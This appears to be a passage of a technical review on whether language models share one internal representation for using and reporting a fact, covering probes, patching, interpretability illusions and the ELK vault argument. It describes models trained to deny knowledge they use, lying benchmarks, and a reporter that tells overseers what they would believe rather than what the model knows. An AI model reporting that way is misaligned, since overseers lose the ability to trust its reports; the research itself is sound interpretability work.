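# Shared versus separate internal representations for knowing and reporting in neural networks

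## What it means for a network to know something and to report it

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To predict well, a model has to work out internally many things that the text leaves unstated. Researchers can study any one of these things by checking whether the model's behaviour depends on it or by asking the model about it. Nothing in the model's design or training guarantees that its answer comes from the same internal state that guides its behaviour.

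Line breaking is a simple case. Source code, chat logs and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to end each line in the right place. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width limit from the earlier lines, subtract the count from the limit, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. With a limit of 40 characters, the first line of the Gettysburg Address ends after "Four score and seven years ago our", which is 34 characters long, because a space and the word "fathers" would bring it to 42. A person writing on paper can see the edge of the page, but the model's input is a list of integers, so it has to compute the count.

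One can also ask the model how many characters the line holds, and answering requires a count too. The network might use the same count for both tasks, or it might compute a second one when asked. If it computes a second count, the two can differ. For example, the model might break the line correctly after 34 characters but answer 38.

### How a transformer carries information

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In a large model, this vector is a list of several thousand numbers. The network's weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, while its activations are the numbers it computes as it runs. A fact such as the capital of France is stored in the weights even when no prompt calls for it, whereas the length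 of the current line exists only in the activations.

Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, a description that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The network is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

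$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h$ is the vector at one position. Attention brings in information from other positions. It compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each token up to that point, and copies in more from the places where the two match. The feed-forward part works only on the information already at its own position. After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

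$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. The possible tokens include line breaks and digits.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens it to an addressable memory, where one component writes to some part of the vector and a later component reads from it. This shared stream can hold more than one representation of the same information, where a representation is a pattern in the activations that carries a piece of information. A vector of several thousand numbers has room for many such patterns.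 Two representations of a character count, for example, could lie along different directions, at different layers or at different token positions, and different later components could read each of them. A shared stream therefore doesn't show whether the network has one representation or two, which depends on the patterns within the stream.

To look for a count, researchers usually begin with a linear probe. They run the model on many texts and record the vector $h$ at each token, along with the true number of characters in the line so far. Then they fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ comes as close as possible to the true number. If the formula also works on texts not used in the fitting, the count is readable from the activations, and $w$ gives a direction along which to read it. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is true, the probe is a classifier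 that sorts activations into two groups.

A probe is separate from the network and does not affect its computation. Researchers supply the labels it is trained to predict, and it may pick up information that no later layer uses. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) therefore warns against reading too much into a probe's success. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activation pattern during a run and see whether the behaviour changes too.

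### Knowing and reporting

According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the most common definition in the field is that a model knows something if it correctly answers the corresponding question. This definition is convenient for scoring benchmarks but useless for comparing knowing with reporting, because it treats them as the same thing. Under this definition, a model that broke every line correctly but miscounted when asked would not know the count.

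Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition that lets the two come apart. For a question $q$, they take all pairs $\Omega$ of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong one $\tilde{a}$ ("Paris" and "London", say, for the capital of France). They then measure how often some scoring method $S$ ranks the correct answer higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

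A value of 1 means that $S$ ranks every pair correctly. An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method may also use its activations, for instance through a probe. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method does better than every external one by a margin too large for chance. This definition is precise and easy to compute, but it counts whatever a probe can extract as the model's knowledge, including information that doesn't affect anything the model does.

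Philosophers have tended to require more of a network before saying that it knows something. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for representations that play a causal role in the system's behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends the assumption behind this search, that representations at least partly drive what these models do, rather than memorised text and table look-up alone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, instead treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. They accept that such a system might have no readily accessible internal representation of the belief.

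For the question of shared or separate representations, a workable definition is that a network knows something if it carries the information and its behaviour depends on it. A probe can provide evidence that the information is present, but only a change in behaviour can show that the network uses it. This definition is operational and implies nothing about consciousness. "Belief" can be defined the same way, except that a belief may be false.

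A report is what the model outputs in answer to a question about a fact, its confidence or its own state. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model in conversation has no clear boundary between acting and speaking, since it produces text in both cases. Use and report can still be distinguished by whether the text states the information or only depends on it. For example, a line break depends on the character count without stating it, whereas the answer "34" states it.

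In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained models to treat the user as a woman and to deny any knowledge of the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, one of these models uses the user's gender, writing "je suis allée" with the feminine ending. When the user asks whether the model believes they are male or female, it reports that it has no information.

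### What a report can be about

Most questions people ask a model are about the world, including the text in its context window. They might ask for the capital of France or the length of a line, and anyone with access to the facts can check the answer.

A report can also be about how likely the model is to be right. In one of their methods, Gekhman and colleagues show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and measure the probability of the token "True". *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) asks for what psychologists call a feeling-of-knowing judgment, before the model has tried to retrieve anything. A single report of this kind is hard to call right or wrong, but over many questions one can compare the stated confidence with how often the model is correct.

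A model can also report on its own states, reasons or preferences. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two options that differ in several graded attributes, then compare the attribute a model names as most important with the one that weighed most in its choices. The fact being reported is inside the network, so outsiders cannot look it up. Accuracy is also weaker evidence here than it is for other reports, because a model could state its preference correctly from training text that describes what assistants of its type prefer, without the preference itself helping to produce the statement.

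### When a report is false

Suppose a model is asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and fails to give the correct answer, Oasis. The network may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it in response to the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, distinguishes the two cases using only the model's behaviour. It puts each question to the model several times and computes the share of gradable answers that are correct. A model "encodes" a fact if this share exceeds one half on at least one task that recreates the fact's original setting, such as completing the source passage from the point just before the answer. It "knows" the fact only if the share exceeds one half on all of four differently worded questions, two of which run in the reverse direction.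 If the model encodes a fact but does not know it, the paper counts this as a failure of recall. This definition of "knows" is stricter than the operational sense above, under which a network can know a fact in one context and not in another.

A false answer may also be a sincere error, where the network represents the wrong band and reports it faithfully. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if what it states is true (or almost always true), and undeluded if what it believes is true. By these definitions, a sincere error is honest but untruthful.

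*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Cooney and colleagues drop the intent and require only that the model believe the statement to be false in the context where it makes it. They also note that a false statement can look like a lie from the outside without being one. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still represent the sky as blue, in which case the claim is a lie. But it may instead have come to represent the sky as green, or it may have learned only to produce those words after that question, with no internal trace of asserting a falsehood.

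Separate copies would add a case that these definitions do not fit well. If the part of the network that answers questions held a wrong count while the part that breaks lines held the right one, the answer would contradict something the network knows but match the only count available to the answering part. Whether that is dishonest depends partly on how the word is defined, but detecting it would require different tools from those used to detect lies.

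### Four views

The simplest view is that a network computes a value once and uses that one representation both to reason and to report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes the fullest case for this view, at least for a small set of representations that a model can put into words.

Others hold that a network has separate copies of the same information, one for using it and one for reporting it, so either copy can change without the other. The line-breaking case is an example. *Global Workspace* also examines this case and is a source for this view. Both views can be right, but about different tasks.

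A network might also hold information in one store and use a separate mechanism to select what it reports. For example, a model told that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red should answer "blue" if asked what Anna believes and "red" if asked the cup's actual colour. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) argue in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that the same type of slot holds both values, and that a separate mechanism selects which one the model reads out at the point of the question.

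The last view is about evidence and is neutral on architecture. It holds that finding information with a probe that is missing from the model's output does not by itself show two representations. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* (Oliver's Notes) lists other causes, including a later component that suppresses the answer and an incomplete route to the output.

### Why it matters

People increasingly rely on models for things they cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that steers by a camera and a laser scanner. Its operator receives the same data but cannot interpret the scanner's cloud of points, so the drone may have a much better estimate of how far away an obstacle is. The operator can ask the drone for the distance. If the drone answers from the same estimate it steers by, a long record of avoiding obstacles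 is a good reason to trust what it reports about them. If it answers from a separate estimate, that record gives little reason to trust its answers, and correcting them in training might improve them without changing how the drone steers.

The Alignment Research Center made the general problem well known in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The problem matters more when the question is about the AI itself. Cooney and colleagues note that some safety arguments rest on claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", held with at least 95% confidence. The model's denial supports such a claim only if having the goal would affect its answer. A probe that reads the internal state behind the denial has the same weakness if a different state drives the model's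 behavior.

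## How to test whether two uses share one representation

A model's use of a fact and its report of that fact share a representation if both causally depend on one internal state, and rely on separate copies if each depends on its own state. Researchers have five kinds of test for this. The weaker ones compare patterns in the activations, which is easy but gives only indirect evidence, because the definition concerns causal dependence. The strongest one changes a state that one task depends on and measures the effect on the other task.

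In the line-breaking case, a researcher would record activations while the model continues a text of fixed width, and again while it answers a question about the line's length. A probe trained on the first set gives a direction $w_{\text{use}}$, and a probe trained on the second gives $w_{\text{report}}$.

### Comparing two directions

The simplest test is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

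$$\cos(w_{\text{use}}, w_{\text{report}}) = \frac{w_{\text{use}} \cdot w_{\text{report}}}{\|w_{\text{use}}\| \, \|w_{\text{report}}\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 3,584 dimensions, so the typical size by chance is about 0.017.

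That figure assumes that activations vary equally in every dimension, and they don't. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that the activations they study effectively occupy fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Random directions within 100 dimensions have cosines of about 0.1, roughly nine times what the formula gives for the full space. A cosine of 0.08 might therefore be due to chance.

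A low cosine is even harder to interpret, as a small example shows. Suppose the activations have two entries,

$$h = (z + n,\; 0.1n)$$

where $z$ is the fact and $n$ is unrelated noise. The fact affects only the first entry, so the network writes it along $(1, 0)$. A probe along that direction returns $z + n$, noise included. A probe with weights $(1, -10)$ returns $(z + n) - 10 \times 0.1n = z$ exactly. The cosine between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -10)$ is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10, so the two directions are 84 degrees apart. Yet there is only one variable here, and the network writes it in only one place. The probe points elsewhere because most of its weight goes towards cancelling the noise.

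The two directions in the example correspond to two common ways of building a probe. The difference in means is the average activation when a property holds, $\mu_1$, minus the average when it does not, $\mu_0$. Regression also takes account of how the entries vary together, which the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records:

$$w_{\text{means}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad w_{\text{regression}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

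If the noise averages out, the first formula gives $(1, 0)$ in the example and the second gives $(1, -10)$. Roughly, a difference in means estimates the direction in which the network writes the fact, while regression finds the best direction for reading it.

People who decode brain signals have the same problem. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* describes a decoder's weights as filters, and warns that a large weight on a channel need not mean that the channel resembles the decoded signal. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses a formula from Haufe and colleagues to get from the weights back to the pattern. For a single probe it is

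$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\text{Var}(w \cdot h)}$$

which turns $(1, -10)$ back into $(1, 0)$ in the example.

The two directions can differ in how much they change a model's behavior. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make the language model LLaMA-7B more truthful by adding a direction to its activations, which is known as steering. On a test built around common misconceptions, adding the difference in means raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5 to 42.3, while adding the probe's weights raised it only to 34.8. They also trained a second probe constrained to be perpendicular to the first, and it still beat chance, so two probes can detect the same property in the same data even when the cosine between them is zero.

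The cosine between two probes depends partly on how strongly the fitting procedure penalises large weights. According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), the weights of a logistic regression on balanced, centred data approach the difference in means as this penalty grows, while a weak penalty amplifies directions in which the activations hardly vary. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared directions for accuracy and stated confidence. The cosines stayed below 0.04 with regression weights but reached +0.26 or −0.63 with differences in means, depending on the prompt.

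### Matching prompt, layer and position

Comparisons of directions also have to hold the prompt as constant as possible. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that supposedly show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction was the difference between mean activations on prompts that announced a test and prompts that resembled ordinary use. Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings, but on different halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, even though the concept and the task text were the same.

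This complicates comparing use with report, because a question about a fact must be worded differently from a prompt that only calls for using it. A cosine of 0.37 between $w_{\text{use}}$ and $w_{\text{report}}$ would be no lower than the cosine Noël obtained by rewording alone. A better design includes several wordings for each task, so researchers can check whether directions differ more between tasks than within them.

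Differences in layer and token position can also lower the cosine between two directions. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the direction that carries a count can change from one layer to the next. If $w_{\text{use}}$ comes from layer 10 at the last word of a line and $w_{\text{report}}$ comes from layer 20 at the end of a question, a low cosine could result from the different layers and positions rather than the different tasks. Comparing the tasks at the same layer and matching positions can still miss a shared representation. Both tasks might get the count by attending to one earlier token, in which case the shared state is at that token rather than at the positions where the model acts or answers.

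### Transferring a probe

Instead of comparing the weights of two probes, one can train a probe on the first task and test it on the second. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the next word fits on the line, the usual score is the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{use} \to \text{report}} = P\left(w_{\text{use}} \cdot h^{+} > w_{\text{use}} \cdot h^{-}\right)$$

Here $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are randomly chosen activations from the reporting task, one where the property holds and one where it doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

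Transfer has an advantage over the plain cosine, which is that differences between probes count only if they affect what the probes return on real data. In the noise example, the two directions return $z + n$ and $z$. If $z$ and $n$ vary equally, these outputs have a correlation of 0.71, even though the cosine between the directions is 0.10. A version of the cosine that weights each dimension by the covariance of the data gives exactly this correlation:

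$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well the ordinary and weighted cosines between probes predict transfer across models, layers and subjects. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The weighted cosine is therefore probably the better one to report, but it requires labelled data from the second task. It also predicts transfer less well for difference-in-means probes, where it explained 79% of the variance.

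A probe's failure to transfer is poor evidence for separate representations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on cases where a model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on all of them, so a common direction existed that the narrower training sets had failed to pick out. However, steering a smaller model along the common direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along most of the narrower directions helped. The paper suggests that the common direction may be a mixture of narrower ones that causally affect the model's answers. If so, a probe can transfer well along a direction that the network does not use.

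### Control tasks

A high score can also reflect what the probe learned during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network has no reason to represent these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure of selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

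$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe's accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the network, even though it is slightly higher.

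The best control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. Noël adapted the idea to differences in means and found that a direction with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of published scores, because the two groups of prompts differed in surface form.

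Even a highly selective probe cannot show that the network uses the information, or how many copies of it there are.

### Comparing subspaces

Since a network may carry a fact along several directions, comparing only the best direction for each task could miss an overlap. Researchers can instead find $k$ perpendicular directions for each task and put them, at unit length, into the columns of matrices $U$ and $V$. The principal angles $\theta_i$ between the two subspaces come from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $U^\top V$:

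$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(U^\top V), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

The smallest principal angle between two subspaces is the angle between their best-aligned pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the best-aligned pair perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If three angles are near zero and the rest are near 90 degrees, the subspaces have about three dimensions in common.

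The mean angle expected by chance again depends on the dimensions of the subspaces and of the space containing them. For random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space, Miao and Ungar give a mean angle of 79.1 degrees, so a mean of 79 degrees in that setting would not be evidence of overlap.

Subspaces built from regression weights have the same noise-cancellation problem as the weights themselves. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) distinguishes the subspace that best separates correct from incorrect answers from the subspace in which an intervention flips the model's predicted correctness. The two can differ, and the second, causal subspace matters more when testing for a shared representation. Modest overlap between causal subspaces can be enough for shared control. Steele and colleagues trained two eight-dimensional subspaces to control two forms of belief, and the three largest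 cosines between them were only 0.53 to 0.59, but each subspace controlled the other form at 74–97% of its own range in models without instruction training.

### Comparing the components that matter

Attribution starts from the model's output and estimates how much each internal component contributed to it. Let $x_i$ be the output of component $i$ in a normal run, $x_i'$ its output in a baseline run (with the component off, say), and $F$ a measure of performance, such as the log-probability of the model's answer. A common estimate, integrated gradients, is

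$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\, dt$$

The integral averages how sensitive the output is to the component as the network moves from the baseline to the normal run. Doing this for both tasks gives two lists of scores, $a_{\text{use}}$ and $a_{\text{report}}$, and the test is the cosine between them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call this cosine attribution similarity in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They measured an average of 0.34 in models that reported their learned preferences accurately and 0.08 in models that did not.

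Comparing component scores between two tasks addresses the causal question more directly than a probe does, because a component that holds information without affecting the output scores zero. But two tasks can have similar scores because they share general machinery, such as the components that find the relevant part of a prompt. Atkinson and colleagues limited this problem by scoring only small additions to a frozen model that had already learned the general task. Low similarity is also inconclusive, because one stored value could feed two different sets of later components, and those components might dominate the scores. The scores only approximate the effects of interventions, so they need to be checked against real interventions.

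### Changing a state and watching the other task

A second small example shows why intervention is necessary. Suppose the activations are

$$h = (z, z)$$

and the model's behaviour depends on the first entry while its report depends on the second. These are separate copies by definition. But a probe with weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(0.5, 0.5)$ decodes $z$ perfectly, and so does any other whose weights sum to 1. The probes for use and report could be identical, with a cosine of 1 and perfect transfer, and nothing in their accuracy would reveal the two copies. Changing the first entry does reveal them, because the behaviour changes and the report stays the same.

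In a real network, the usual way to make such a change is patching. Run the model on text $A$, where the line has 34 characters, and on text $B$, where it has 20. Then replace the part of $B$'s activation along a unit direction $v$ with the corresponding part of $A$'s. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write this as

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

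To test for sharing, one finds a direction $v_{\text{use}}$ that changes where the model breaks the line and then applies the same patch while the model answers the question. If $E$ is the effect of a patch beyond that of a random one, the transfer is

$$T = \frac{E_{\text{report}}(v_{\text{use}})}{E_{\text{use}}(v_{\text{use}})}$$

A value of $T$ near 1 suggests a shared representation and a value near 0 suggests separate copies, but neither is conclusive. In the second example, patching along $(1, 0)$ changes only the behaviour. Patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes both entries, so the report also changes and $T$ equals 1 despite the two copies. Both patches control the behaviour completely, so a search that looks only at behaviour could return either. A convincing case for sharing therefore also requires that a serious search fail to find a patch that changes the behaviour without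 changing the report.

A low value of $T$ can occur even if the two uses share a representation. The report might depend on the same state at another layer or position, or a normally inactive backup component might restore the original answer.

Some researchers look for what is unique to each direction. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) removes from one direction its component along the other,

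$$w_{A,\perp} = w_A - \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\|w_B\|^2}\, w_B$$

and steers with the remainder. This can show that two directions have distinct effects, but the remainder need not be a second copy of anything. In the noise example, removing $(1, 0)$ from $(1, -10)$ leaves $(0, -10)$, along which there is only noise. A later component that reads $z$ with weights $(1, -10)$ would still respond strongly to steering along it.

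### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Researchers often find $v_{\text{use}}$ with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction or subspace until patching it produces the desired output. The main objection is that the search may find a subspace that produces this output when patched but that the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen with two perpendicular directions. One is disconnected: it differs between runs $A$ and $B$, but no later component responds to it. The other is dormant: it could change the output, but it has the same value in both runs. Suppose the activations along these two directions are $(1, 0)$ in run $A$ and $(0, 0)$ in run $B$. Patching $B$ along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

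$$(0, 0) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\; 0.5)$$

The dormant entry is now 0.5, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. The patch has used the information in one direction to activate the other, so the diagonal can be mistaken for the place where the network keeps the fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found cases of this in real language models, and argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this error than patches inside feed-forward layers.

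Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

An illusory patch could mislead a comparison of use and report in either direction. It might change both outputs through a dormant route, which would look like sharing. It might also change the behaviour through such a route while the report still depends on the real state, which would look like separate copies.

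A successful patch is informative only if the search behind it is restricted, usually to linear transformations of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that may transform the activations in any reversible way before patching them can match any network to any algorithm. They also got perfect patching results on a language task from models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

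Linear searches can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which can activate hidden pathways. To measure this risk, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on every normal test prompt. When they ran distributed alignment search on a pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes depended mostly on the planted pathways (excluding one type designed to be especially hard to see). The distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural activation did not identify these cases.

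It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, but in a search they had deliberately prevented from using the direction most likely to be genuine. Their check holds later neurons within their normal ranges and measures how much of the effect disappears, so it can miss a pathway in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. Given these results, the objection is a reason to run extra checks, but not to dismiss interventions in general.

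Steele and colleagues take several such precautions. They restrict the search to linear subspaces, subtract the effect of random subspaces, and test on items not used in the search. They also look for results that fitting alone would be unlikely to produce, such as control over a second task not used in the search. For one of their mechanisms, they remove the subspace during a normal run, with nothing patched in, to check that the network normally depends on it.

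| Test | What a positive result supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of two directions | Above the right chance level, the probes rely on similar patterns | Whether the network uses either pattern; a low value is compatible with a single variable |
| Probe transfer | Information readable in one task is readable in the same way in the other | Whether there are one or two copies; failure may mean that training missed a common direction |
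| Principal angles | The two subspaces have some dimensions in common | Whether the common dimensions affect the output; modest overlap may be enough for full control |
| Attribution similarity | The same components contribute to both outputs | Whether those components carry the fact or do general work; a low value is weak evidence against sharing |
| Intervention across tasks | A state that controls the use also controls the report | Whether the patch moved two copies at once or activated a route the network does not normally use |

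## The argument that training may produce a reporter that does not use what the model knows

The tests above apply to a network that already exists. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), considers what happens when people train a network to answer questions about things it understands better than they do. It argues that the network might learn to give the answers people would believe, without using what it has worked out itself. The report illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault.

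### The vault and the two reporters

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI is built around a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

Some actions lead to footage that looks good even though the outcome is bad. For example, a thief might put up a screen that shows the camera a diamond in its usual place, and then take the real one. To predict this footage, the predictor has to work out that the screen will go up, so it has information that the footage does not show.

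The designers add a reporter to access this information. The reporter is a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and it can read everything the predictor computes. People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully about harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is and restates it in human terms. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. If $s$ is the predictor's full internal state, $v$ the footage and $a$ the actions, then

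$$\text{translator: } \text{answer} = T(s), \qquad \text{simulator: } \text{answer} = H(v, a)$$

where $T$ translates and $H$ imitates human reasoning. With a human simulator, the network has two estimates of where the diamond is, one behind its predictions and one behind its reports. These are separate copies, even though the reporter could have read the first estimate at any time.

### The argument and a worked example

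The argument has four premises:

1. The predictor has information that people lack, and uses it to predict.
2. People can reliably label only the scenes they are able to judge.
3. On those scenes the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so the labels do not favour either.
4. Training then favours whichever reporter is simpler or faster, and this may be the simulator.

If all four hold, the reporter may answer from a second, human-like estimate while the predictor's own estimate goes unread.

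Suppose people label 1,000 training scenes, none of which involves tampering that they could miss. The AI later faces 50 scenes in which a thief has taken the diamond and the footage still shows it. If the predictor understands every scene, the two reporters score as follows:

| Scenes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training scenes without undetectable tampering | 1,000 correct (100%) | 1,000 correct (100%) |
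| 50 later scenes with undetectable tampering | 50 correct (100%) | 0 correct (0%) |

The two reporters get the same training score. Asking people to label the 50 difficult scenes would favour the simulator, because they would write that the diamond is safe. The simulator would then match all 1,050 labels and the translator only 1,000. Ordinary labelling mistakes could also favour the simulator. If people mislabelled 10 of the original 1,000 scenes in ways that the simulator could predict, it would match all 1,000 labels and the translator would match 990.

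### How well the premises hold up

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they list some informal signs of it. One is that a feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this is why the network predicts well. This is close to the operational definition of knowing used here, and the vault's predictor plausibly meets it. The premise that the model knows the fact is less secure for a language model, which may not need to work out whether a given sentence is true.

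People can also extend the range of scenes they can judge. One person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the footage, and then write the label. A reporter that copied the second person would get some of these labels wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would fit the labels and still miss any trick that depends on physics people don't understand. AI assistants could teach people more of the physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that training a network to predict well may take much less computation than explaining to people what it has learned.

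The fourth premise is the least certain. Designers can add a penalty for complexity or computing time, so that training minimises

$$\text{error on the labels} + \lambda \times \text{cost of the reporter}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have zero error, so the cheaper one wins. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, which is expensive, but the expense does not grow with the predictor. The translator needs only a way to find a few human concepts in the predictor's state. How much that costs depends on how the predictor represents the world.

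In an easy case, the predictor records what is at each position $(x, y, z)$, and the translator looks for the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault. Translation would be harder if the predictor represented the scene as physical fields, because the translator would have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and then objects before it could identify a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They think such a tidy mismatch is unlikely, and worry more about a predictor whose concepts have no simple relation to human ones. If the mismatch is large enough, the translator is more complex than the simulator.

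A penalty on computing time is more promising because the translator only has to look up the result of the predictor's difficult inference, while the simulator has to work out a conclusion from the footage. The translator's advantage could grow as the inferences get harder. But the simulator might still be faster if human-style reasoning about the training scenes is fairly easy and the translator has to consult a vast number of the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than their others, and they leave open whether a well-chosen set of training scenes could make translation reliably faster.

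In a language model, the simulator may also be able to reuse what the model has already learned. Training on human text teaches the model a great deal about what people believe and say, so it would not have to learn to simulate human reasoning from scratch.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately argue from the worst case, rejecting a training method if they can describe one coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. But they also say it is plausible at first sight that a reporter would simply learn to translate the model's knowledge. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that a trained reporter uses this knowledge, but it is not an estimate of how often a reporter would fail to do so.

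### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

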